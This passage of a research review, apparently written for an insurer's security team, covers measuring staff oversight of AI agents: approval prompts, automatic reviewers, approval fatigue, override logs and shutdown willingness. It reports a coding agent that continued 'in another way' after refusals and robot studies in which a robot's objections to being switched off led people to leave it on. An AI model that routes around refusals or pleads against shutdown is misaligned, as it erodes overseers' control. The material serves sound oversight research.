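The effects on the job itself are small. The effect on satisfaction, 0.15 standard deviations, is about a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. The effects on privacy and dignity are about three to four times larger, but Nikolova had not preregistered that analysis, as she had the main experiment. The results barely changed when she excluded 218 people who had failed a comprehension check or answered unusually fast.

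Participants rated the AI systems as about as effective as supervisors but less respectful. Evidence that the insurer's monitor catches bad commands might therefore do little to reassure a developer who feels watched, so a survey should measure perceived effectiveness and respect separately.

The wage participants considered fair hardly changed when a job involved surveillance they disliked, so fair pay was an insensitive measure of discontent. Participants chose from bands €500 wide, which would hide small differences, and they may also think of wages as payment for work rather than compensation for indignity.

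Nikolova expected that keeping human supervisors would soften the reaction to AI, but it didn't. Both descriptions with AI mentioned cameras and wearable devices, such as helmets with sensors, while the supervisors in the human-only description just walked around the factory. People may have objected to the cameras and helmets rather than to the AI, which would also explain why adding supervisors made no difference. A description in which supervisors watched the same camera feeds would help to test this.

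All participants imagined the job and rated how they thought somebody else would feel about it. Their average age was about 55 and roughly half were employed, though the effects did not differ detectably by employment. All three descriptions promised that the factory would use the data only for safety, so the experiment can't show whether that promise reassured anyone. The effects may not be the same size at the insurer, because it is monitoring an agent and the factory was monitoring its workers.

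### The dispute at Meta

In April 2026, the technology company Meta told its US staff that it would install software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in certain work applications, and to take occasional pictures of their screens. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents, which still struggled with tasks such as using dropdown menus. A spokesperson said that Meta would use the data only for training, not to assess performance, and that safeguards protected sensitive content, according to Geo News' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Andrew Bosworth, the head of technology, told staff that they could not opt out on their work laptops.

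Meta employees started a petition and put up flyers in cafeterias and bathrooms. Futurism reported that one engineer's critical post reached nearly 20,000 colleagues. By June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request a full exemption, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. The organisers said this was not enough and demanded that Meta scrap the programme.

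A security failure stopped the programme. An engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recordings, which included private conversations, and Meta switched the programme off within hours. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the pause on 22 June. The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as still suspended. Meta had not cancelled it, but indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned.

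Meta has not explained how it used the data. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, a manager said in July that the latest models had not been trained on the data, while Bosworth said it was more useful than expected. In a leaked recording, Bosworth also said the campaign had made the company worse.

The petition shows that some employees resisted, but not how common resistance was. Futurism reported that Meta planned to dismiss nearly 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, which implies a total of almost 80,000 employees, of whom about 2% signed. The share must have been higher among the US staff whom Meta recorded. Many people who agreed with the petition may also not have signed it, especially with layoffs coming. The 20,000 views don't measure resistance any better, since people also read posts they disagree with.

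An anonymous survey of a random sample would have given a much better estimate. Meta could also have counted how many employees paused the recording or requested an exemption. Pausing once to open a bank statement is a use Meta intended, so the count would need to separate it from pausing repeatedly all day, which is probably resistance.

Some employees worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and others feared that they were training their own replacements. Better security would address only the first worry.

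Meta collected the data to train AI, not to check what an agent was doing, so the dispute is weak evidence about how employees react to safety monitoring. It is better evidence about how they react to promises about their data, because Bosworth had described the data as "tightly controlled" before the engineer found that it wasn't. The insurer's log would also make good training data, so the security team should ask employees about that use in a separate item. The team should also expect employees' trust in its access rules to depend on whether those rules actually limit access.

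### Job quality for the people who watch

Developers may resent the log without ever opening it, while the analysts have to read it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which saved no work. Participants described feeling bored, tired or useless. One focused on answers that had received full marks and felt bad because every correction took points away from a student. Another looked for students the AI might wrongly fail and had a better experience with the same material. Having a purpose apparently helped, though this is based on two people's accounts.

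Twenty minutes is too short to show how such work feels after months. The eight tutors who oversaw the learning assistant did so for a full semester, commenting on at least five conversations a week alongside their teaching. They called the work tiring, boring and tedious. The time it took was manageable, but one tutor described the work as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

Their most persistent complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The comments mostly didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first, and the assistant received only one revision based on them, in week 9. An analyst who sends alerts to a queue and hears nothing back could feel much the same. The insurer could ask its analysts whether they know what happens after they report a problem, and fix the process if they don't.

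In week 9, the tutors also received new features, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They liked both, and the sense of mastery rose for all but one of them. Although several praised the sharing page for creating a sense of community, all but one rated the task as equally sociable or less sociable than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made tutors notice how little contact the task had offered.

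The result could easily have other explanations, since there were only eight participants and they were near the end of a busy semester. But if an improvement raises people's expectations, their ratings can fall in a before-and-after survey, and a company that looked only at the scores might remove a feature its staff value.

Making monitoring more pleasant for the people who watch can make it worse for the people being recorded. One group in the grading workshops designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny or strange student answers, and a participant said it would be extremely motivating. A similar board at the insurer might cheer up the analysts but make monitoring worse for the developers, and a survey of the analysts alone would not measure that harm.

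Neither study measured whether bored overseers miss more errors. This is plausible, so a company's survey of job quality may identify a possible cause of poor monitoring, but it doesn't measure how well overseers monitor. The tutors also read only a few conversations a week, with no emergencies, which is very different from a full-time job with alerts.

### Attention

People can look busy without paying attention. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described long exchanges with an AI system that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix things. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third checked an AI system's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Failures could make people pay more attention again. One person became more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

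The same researchers then tested attention directly by having 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent made a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An analyst's confidence in her review is therefore weak evidence that she has caught every mistake.

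Asking how thoroughly people had checked worked better. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden mistake and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. The question may help compare one analyst's reviews with each other, but ranking analysts by it would be a mistake.

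The benefit of seeing a failure may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had contained an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, analysts who see mostly harmless alerts are poorly placed to notice the rare serious one.

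The researchers recorded participants' screens, keystrokes and cursor movements, tracked their gaze with smart glasses and took physiological readings from a watch. If an employer did the same to its analysts, the monitoring would be more intrusive than the programme Meta's employees protested against, and much of the data would be useless. The watch readings did not distinguish hidden mistakes that people fixed from those they missed, and gaze did not reliably do so either.

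Simpler measures did better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. On the tasks where they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps reading or thinking. Worker-surveillance software that treats keystrokes as a sign of diligence could therefore give careful reviewers lower scores.

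## Approving, refusing and interrupting AI actions

The logs of coding agents contain direct evidence of override. For each approval prompt, the log records whether the developer approved or refused the command and how long she took to answer. It also records when she interrupted the agent and whether she had switched on automatic approval, which lets commands run without a prompt.

A refusal is clearly an override. An interruption is closer to an override than to a shutdown, because the developer usually stops the agent to correct something and then lets it continue. Automatic approval is an ordinary setting unless the employer requires approval prompts, in which case it is a bypass. The log entry looks the same either way, so the security team has to read it alongside the company's rules.

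### How oversight changes with experience

The largest published records of this kind concern Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares people at different levels of experience, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced people interrupted about 9%.

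Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Newcomers check each action before it happens and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a safety team that counted only refused prompts would wrongly conclude that experienced users had lost interest in supervising. But several other explanations fit the same data.

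One possible explanation for the rise in automatic approval is that people who use it are more likely to keep using the agent. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, of whom 20 always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If all 20 reach their 750th session but only 30 of the other 80 do, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. Tracking only the people who reached 750 sessions, from their first session onwards, would test this.

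Claude Code's default setting may also matter. It asked for approval of each action, so some newcomers may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to switch it on. Anthropic mentions this possibility and also says that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Automatic approval itself could also explain part of the rise in interruptions. A developer who answers prompts can correct the agent by refusing a command, but under automatic approval she has to interrupt it. Her turns may also last longer because the agent no longer stops for her answers. If experienced users' turns lasted 1.8 times as long, the number of interruptions per minute would be the same despite the rise from 5% to 9%.

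Many interruptions have little to do with danger. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the person already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but a safety team that counted every interruption as a caught mistake would greatly overcount the mistakes people caught.

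Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. As with the stop button, the count may have fallen only because the agent made fewer mistakes.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Both figures cover only the prompts that people still saw, and as of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

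An approval rate this high would be correct if 97% of the commands were fine. Suppose that two developers at the insurance company, Ana and Ben, each answer 1,000 prompts, of which 20 are for harmful commands. Both refuse 70 and approve 93%, but Ana refuses 18 of the harmful commands and Ben refuses 2. A third developer, Carla, refuses only 9 commands, but 8 of them are harmful.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
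|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% | 99.1% |
| Harmful commands refused | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| Harmless commands refused | 52 of 980 | 68 of 980 | 1 of 980 |
| False-alarm rate | 5.3% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity index (d′) | 2.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The hit rate is the share of harmful commands that a person refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

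d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. For Ana and Ben, this gives:

Ana: d′ = 1.28 − (−1.62) = 2.90

Ben: d′ = −1.28 − (−1.48) = 0.20

The index d′ comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each command gives the reviewer an impression of danger and that she refuses the command when this impression passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average impressions of harmful and harmless commands. At a d′ of 0, the person refuses both kinds equally often, so Ben is doing little better than refusing commands at random.

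Carla can tell harmful commands from harmless ones about as well as Ana, but she needs much stronger evidence before she refuses. Her threshold is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average harmless command, compared with 1.6 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben. These figures are the z values of their false-alarm rates with the sign reversed. Reluctance to refuse is close to what a survey of acceptance tries to measure, whereas d′ has more to do with skill and attention. Ben may therefore need training or more time per command, while Carla may need to hear that nobody will blame her for a false alarm.

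Calculating the index requires knowing which commands were harmful, which usually means planting harmless test commands that look dangerous. It also requires a fair number of these test commands. With only 20, each one changes the hit rate by five percentage points, and someone who catches all 20 would have an infinite d′. Researchers commonly avoid infinite values by adding half a case to each count.

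### A test with dangerous commands

In 2026, Anthropic studied whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a harmful command while working on a coding task. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not have run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

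An automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action in the person's place, blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of those and refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point over the reviewer alone.

This is strong evidence that a prompt alone doesn't ensure a careful check. It is weaker evidence about the insurer's developers, because they would be protecting their own company's data, while the testers had no project of their own at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells the automatic reviewer. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the automatic reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

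Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their d′ is unknown. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, as the 97% approval rate among ordinary users suggests, it would be about 0.8. If they refused harmless commands as often as harmful ones (13.6%), it would be 0. An earlier version of the automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. That gives a d′ of about 3.6, though 52 cases make this a rough estimate.

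About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, which is also a familiar problem with hospital alerts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. If Anthropic chose at random when each tester saw the command, the number of earlier prompts probably caused the difference. If not, the testers who got through 50 prompts may already have been quicker to approve.

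The same users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan only because they want to refine it, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. Still, the gap suggests that many people who rarely refuse commands will object when asked about the direction of the work. A company that judged its developers' willingness to override AI only by their responses to permission prompts could badly underestimate it.

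Anthropic also compared harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Harm rates measure safety more directly than refusal counts do. But users chose their own mode, and those working on risky systems may have preferred manual approval.

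Automatic review became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, which makes logs from before and after that date hard to compare. A model may now have checked a command that ran without a prompt, whereas earlier such commands often ran unchecked. The agent also returns to manual prompts when the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A developer who sees a prompt now may therefore be looking at a much more unusual command than a year ago.

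### Why developers approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their reasons and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). The share who said they read carefully is much higher than the share of Anthropic's testers who caught the dangerous command. The groups and tasks differ, but the gap is a reason not to rely on self-reports here.

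People reported being more careful when the risk was higher. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Many also approved requests more readily for sensible reasons, such as the agent working in an isolated environment (82%), or their own good experience with the tool or the vendor's reputation (57%).

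Other reasons had little to do with the command. A third of participants said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had stopped caring because the requests kept resembling earlier ones. Another, with three hours left to deliver a piece of work, read nothing and only tested the result. Someone else felt that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

Refusals can be ambiguous as well. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. A developer who clicks "refuse" may mean "not this command" or "not this whole approach", and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish the two. This would also make refusal counts easier to interpret.

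Carefully reviewing a coding agent's code is a poor sign that a developer also approves its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

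Code review and approval prompts protect against different problems. A command that reads a password file or deletes data may leave no trace in the finished code, so a developer could read every line and not notice. Only 20% of the respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. An insurer that measures how thoroughly its staff review code should therefore not use those measurements as evidence about approval prompts.

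Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were less careful. Of these developers, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of no incidents. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

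Dinev and Hu's finding that awareness of a threat predicts the intention to use protective software may therefore not extend to reading prompts. Knowing about incidents does not necessarily make people careless, since developers under heavy workloads might both hear about more incidents and have less time for each prompt. Some may also have shifted their attention from prompts to the agent's output, which 57% of all respondents watched, intervening when needed.

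These developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% cited a risky or destructive command. This agrees fairly well with Anthropic's records, in which the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or provide missing context.

The answers are self-reported, and the survey covered only current agent users. Developers who stopped using agents because the prompts exhausted them or they didn't trust the agents' actions could have answered very differently.

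### Where developers want to keep the decision

Developers mostly want to approve AI's work before it takes effect. The Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues drew 1,193 responses, and the analysis covers 448 of them. These 448 developers made 1,535 statements about particular tasks. In 74% of the statements, they would let AI's work take effect only after they approved it, or wanted AI to do even less. In another 10%, they would let AI decide and act unless they vetoed it, and in 16%, they would let it act with hardly any human involvement.

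Developers often wanted to keep AI entirely out of mentoring, sensitive communication with clients, learning and creative thinking. In design and planning, they typically accepted AI suggestions but wanted to do the work themselves. They were willing to give AI more autonomy in testing and security scans. The more developers identified with a task, the less autonomy they would give AI.

These preferences are about whole tasks rather than single commands, so they are more useful for deciding where to put prompts than for predicting whether anyone will read them.

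People with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, which resembles the pattern in Claude Code. The survey can't show that experience changed their minds, because people who were already comfortable with autonomous AI may have used it more.

### Rules written in advance

Letting people decide beforehand which actions to allow might help if they tire of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. One group approved or refused all 18 actions in a simulated day. In the second group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and passed the other 10 to the participant. The third group wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

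People who wrote rules, together with those rules, blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. The share was 60% when people decided on every action and 54% with the model's help. After statistical adjustment, the gap between writing rules and deciding on every action was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between writing rules and having the model's help was less certain.

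Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. When prompted, participants in the rules group approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Of the 148 such actions that ran in the rules group, participants had explicitly approved 133.

Some of this difference could come from who saw the prompts. For example, 10 of the 35 people in the rules group had already chosen "never" for private information, which left the more permissive people to answer the prompts. Even counting everyone in that group, the agent read private messages for 54% of them, compared with 35% of those who decided on every action. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already been careful, though the experiment did not test this.

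The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. They didn't reliably save time during the exercise, which lasted only a few minutes and included writing the rules, but the saving might grow over weeks of use.

We can also calculate d′ from the real decisions in this experiment. People who decided on every action refused about 60% of the actions that went too far and 6% of those that the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 for the group as a whole. This figure depends on which actions count as going too far. Calling the airport to confirm a flight was counted as going too far, but 88% of the group approved it, perhaps because they welcomed the help. Without that action, d′ would be about 2.0. The insurer would face the same problem with commands that nobody requested but the developer welcomed.

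Participants in all three groups rated their control as high, and the ratings did not differ reliably between groups. A company that compared the designs by asking people whether they felt in control would have missed the 20-point gap.

### When the AI is called an employee

Wording can influence how carefully people check identical work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, then asked them to review and sign off on job descriptions or budgets that contained deliberate errors. Managers were told, at random, that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. They had 20 minutes for up to five documents, and the researchers obtained 813 reliable responses, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*.

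On average, the label made no statistically significant difference, but it did among the 23% of surveyed managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. These managers found about 44% of the errors when the author was an "AI tool" and about 37% when it was an "AI employee", a relative fall of 16%. With the "AI employee" label, the share who asked for further review rose from about 50% to 72%, and managers assigned less of the responsibility to themselves and more to the AI system. Managers were most careful when they thought a person had done the work.

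The subgroup result is interesting but needs repeating. If 23% of the 813 responses came from such companies, each label had only about 60 managers in this subgroup. The study's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), listed error detection and requests for review among the outcomes in advance. That makes it less likely that the researchers picked whichever outcome looked best, but the subgroup result could still be due to chance. The reduction in errors found is also given as 18% in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) but 16% in the March draft.

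Here, the managers who asked for more review also found fewer errors themselves. Many safety teams would welcome more requests for review, but such requests may not be a sign of caution. At the insurer, a developer who sends every doubtful command to the security team might be conscientious, or might have stopped reading because she expects somebody else to do it. To distinguish the two, the log would have to include what she noticed before she passed the command on.

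In the control group, 98% of managers requested an additional review when it was free, but only 45% did when they learned that it would be costly. Almost everyone requests a free review, so researchers can learn very little about any one person from the number of requests. This is why most items in the draft scale mention a drawback.

### Reading a long run of approvals

A developer who approves 200 commands in a row may trust the agent, approve from habit, or be tired or in a hurry. There may also have been nothing worth refusing. The security team could try to separate these explanations by adding test commands that she should refuse to the normal flow of prompts and recording when she catches them. The table gives patterns to look for, which are predictions rather than established findings.

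| Explanation | What the records might show | What might change the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing worth refusing | She refuses the test commands, and an audit finds no bad commands among those she approved | A less reliable agent |
| Trust from experience | Quick answers to familiar commands and slower answers to unusual ones | A visible mistake by the agent |
| Habit | Equally quick answers to every command | A prompt that looks different |
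| Fatigue | She misses more test commands late in a long session | A break, or fewer prompts |
| Time pressure | She misses more test commands just before a deadline | More time for the same work |

Several of these can apply at once, and trust can turn into habit without the developer noticing. Answer times are also noisy, because a developer who takes a minute to approve may have been reading the command or away from the desk. An average over many prompts is more informative than any single answer time.

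The explanation matters most when software learns from past decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Suppose the insurer's agent stopped asking about any kind of command that a developer had approved 20 times. This would save her time if she had good reason to trust the agent with those commands. But if she had approved them because she was tired late on the evening before a release, the agent would treat those approvals as permanent permission.

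## Willingness to shut a system down

A month of logs from the insurance company's developer may contain hundreds of decisions about single commands but no shutdowns. A researcher who waits for real cases might get one yes or no per developer per year, and couldn't tell whether a developer who left the system running was reluctant to shut it down or away from their desk.

Stopping the agent also has worse consequences for her than refusing a command, and consequences change behaviour, as Wiles and colleagues found with managers' requests for extra review. Few people notice a refused command, but everyone waiting for a release notices a stopped agent. A questionnaire that she fills in alone leaves out that audience. She may also lack the authority to stop an agent, since she can end her own session but may need permission to end a colleague's.

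The kind of stop button Article 14 requires is only part of what makes a shutdown possible. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes what people can technically interrupt from who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. For this study, two language models coded about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Perez retained 1,213 of these, and the models found no stop in roughly 80% of them. The missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop for agentic systems and physical harms, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms.

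The 80% figure is a good reason not to assume that staff were unwilling whenever a shutdown didn't happen. It is not the rate at which people fail to stop dangerous AI systems, though, because a system that somebody stopped in time may never have caused a recorded harm.

### Switching off a robot

Some of the most direct measurements of willingness to shut a system down come from experiments with robots. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played a cooperative code-breaking game with a small talking robot for eight minutes. The robot made either good or poor suggestions, in either an agreeable or a disagreeable manner. Participants knew they would have to switch it off afterwards and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When an experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its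 speech slowed as they turned the dial.

All 38 participants in Bartneck and colleagues' analysis switched the robot off, so recording only whether they did so would have shown no difference between its four versions. The time from the instruction until the dial reached "off" did differ, averaging 34.5 seconds for the intelligent, agreeable robot, 11.8 seconds for the unintelligent, disagreeable one, and 15.3 and 17.7 seconds for the other two.

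The groups were very small, so Bartneck and colleagues urge caution. Only eight people met the intelligent, agreeable robot, and their hesitation times varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues treat hesitation as a sign that people saw the robot as alive, but some participants may just have waited politely for it to finish talking.

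Participants had more of a choice in a later experiment. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a humanoid robot that behaved either sociably or like a machine. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected and said it was scared.

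Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 (30%) left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection (2%). Those who tried to switch it off waited an average of 10.0 seconds after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one. A sociable manner had no significant effect on whether people left the robot on. People waited longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when the machine-like robot objected, perhaps because an emotional plea clashed with its earlier behaviour.

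People gave varied reasons for leaving the robot on. Some felt sorry for it or respected its wishes. Others were curious about what it would do next, or pointed out that they had a choice. One participant was unsure how to operate it and didn't want to do anything wrong. Of the 71 people who tried to switch it off, about half needed more than one attempt and 11 needed help. In a log that showed only whether the robot went off unaided, their difficulty with the button would have looked like reluctance.

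How a machine shuts down can also affect how people feel afterwards. In an experiment reported in *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch, then switched it off when asked. When all its motors cut out at once, 17 of 20 students described the movement negatively, often in terms of dying, compared with 3 of 20 when the arm slowly folded itself up first. The students were reacting to a shutdown that had already happened, so the results don't show that a gentler shutdown would make anyone more willing to stop a robot.

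For workplace software, the most useful result is probably that an objection changed what people did. A coding agent can also object, and it could give a much better reason than being scared, such as that stopping halfway through a database change will corrupt the data. The insurer could test this in a simulation by randomly showing developers either a plain confirmation prompt or such a warning, and counting how many in each group still stop the agent. Because the warning could be true in real work, the simulated fault should be one where stopping immediately is clearly right.

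The experiments differ in many other ways from shutting down an AI system at work. The robots had done nothing wrong, so participants never had to judge whether a machine had become dangerous. Participants also had no deadline or waiting colleagues, and they lost no work. They faced a robot with a body, whereas the developer sees text on a screen and can usually start a new session. At the insurer, pity probably matters less and lost work more, though these experiments can't confirm this.

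### The right to stop work

Stop-work authority in industrial safety is a closer comparison. It allows any employee at any level to halt a job when a hazard seems imminent, according to Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*. The article also mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for using this authority.

One way to measure willingness is to ask directly. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Results of the survey on maritime safety* includes an item about stopping work when continuing might endanger the respondent or others ("I stop doing my work if I think it might be dangerous"). The average was above 4 out of 5, which is encouraging, but the item doesn't mention any downside to stopping, and few seafarers would want to admit that they carry on with dangerous work.

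Asking how often people act gives a less flattering picture. In 2010, the consultancy The RAD Group surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, two thirds of them in oil and gas services according to Drilling Contractor (2011). They directly intervened in 39% of the unsafe actions and conditions that they observed, as EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* reports. When they did intervene, they failed to stop the danger 20.7% of the time. The share of observed dangers that they both acted on and stopped was therefore:

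0.39 × (1 − 0.207) = 0.31, or 31%

The difference between the two surveys doesn't prove that the seafarers exaggerated, because the workers were different and correcting a colleague is harder than stopping one's own work. The 39% is also self-reported and leaves out dangers the employees didn't notice.

Researchers call raising safety concerns or suggestions with others "safety voice". It is easier than stopping the job, because someone else can then decide what to do, but it can still feel risky. *Development and validation of employee safety voice scale in the Chinese organizational context* describes employees who stay silent for fear of offending leaders, and argues that Chinese employees need their own scale because they weigh this risk differently from Western employees. An insurer with offices in several countries would have to check that its survey items measure the same thing in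 each. It should also measure voice and willingness to shut a system down separately, since a developer may readily message the security team about a colleague's agent but never stop it herself.

Observation can reveal stops that a survey would miss. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws on three months that a researcher spent at a water utility, going out with six repair crews. The crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew, but they saw this as finding the best way to finish the work. Asking them how often they had "stopped work for safety" could have produced answers close to zero.

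Safety procedures sometimes made these crews consider stopping but rarely led them to do it. If a crew couldn't follow a procedure at a site, the next crew would probably have the same problem, so cancelling the job seemed pointless. Havinga and colleagues suggest giving workers other ways to complete the job that they can arrange themselves. At the insurer, this could mean letting the developer move a doubtful task to an isolated copy of the database. The security team should then count those moves along with shutdowns, because a developer who ends a session "to try it another way" may have stopped a dangerous agent without thinking of it as a shutdown.

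There is little evidence on how well survey answers predict whether employees will actually stop a system. Havinga and colleagues note that few studies have examined what it is like for workers to stop work at all. In aviation, some programmes made people more willing to challenge their superiors during training, but research has not found that crew training as a whole improves safety. Assertiveness may still help, since its effect would be hard to detect when the training covers many other skills and accidents are rare. But higher willingness scores after a workshop don't prove that a company's staff will stop an AI agent.

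### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a person's belief that they can ask questions, seek help and admit mistakes without suffering for it. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 11 items based on the work of the management scholar Amy Edmondson.

| Part of the scale | Sample item | Number of items | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual psychological safety | "I feel safe offering new ideas", even unfinished ones | 4 | .79 |
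| Team respect | Colleagues "could easily describe the value of others' contributions" | 3 | .85 |
| Team learning | Colleagues "raise concerns they have about team plans or decisions" | 4 | .87 |

The respondents were the same 2,257 consulting staff whom Wolfe and colleagues had surveyed about technology acceptance. Those who felt psychologically safer were more likely to use AI tools at work. Among users, however, psychological safety did not predict how often or for how long they had used AI.

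Reich and colleagues did not ask about stopping AI, and their result for adoption may not apply to it. A team could easily forgive someone for being clumsy with a new tool but not for delaying a release by stopping an agent. The items also cover the respondent's own team, but the angriest reaction to a stopped release might come from the sales department.

The average score of 3.91 is hard to interpret because Reich and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1 to 7 in one place and from 1 to 5 in another. The score would be just below the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which would be worrying, but well above the midpoint of a five-point scale. A report should therefore state its answer scale clearly.

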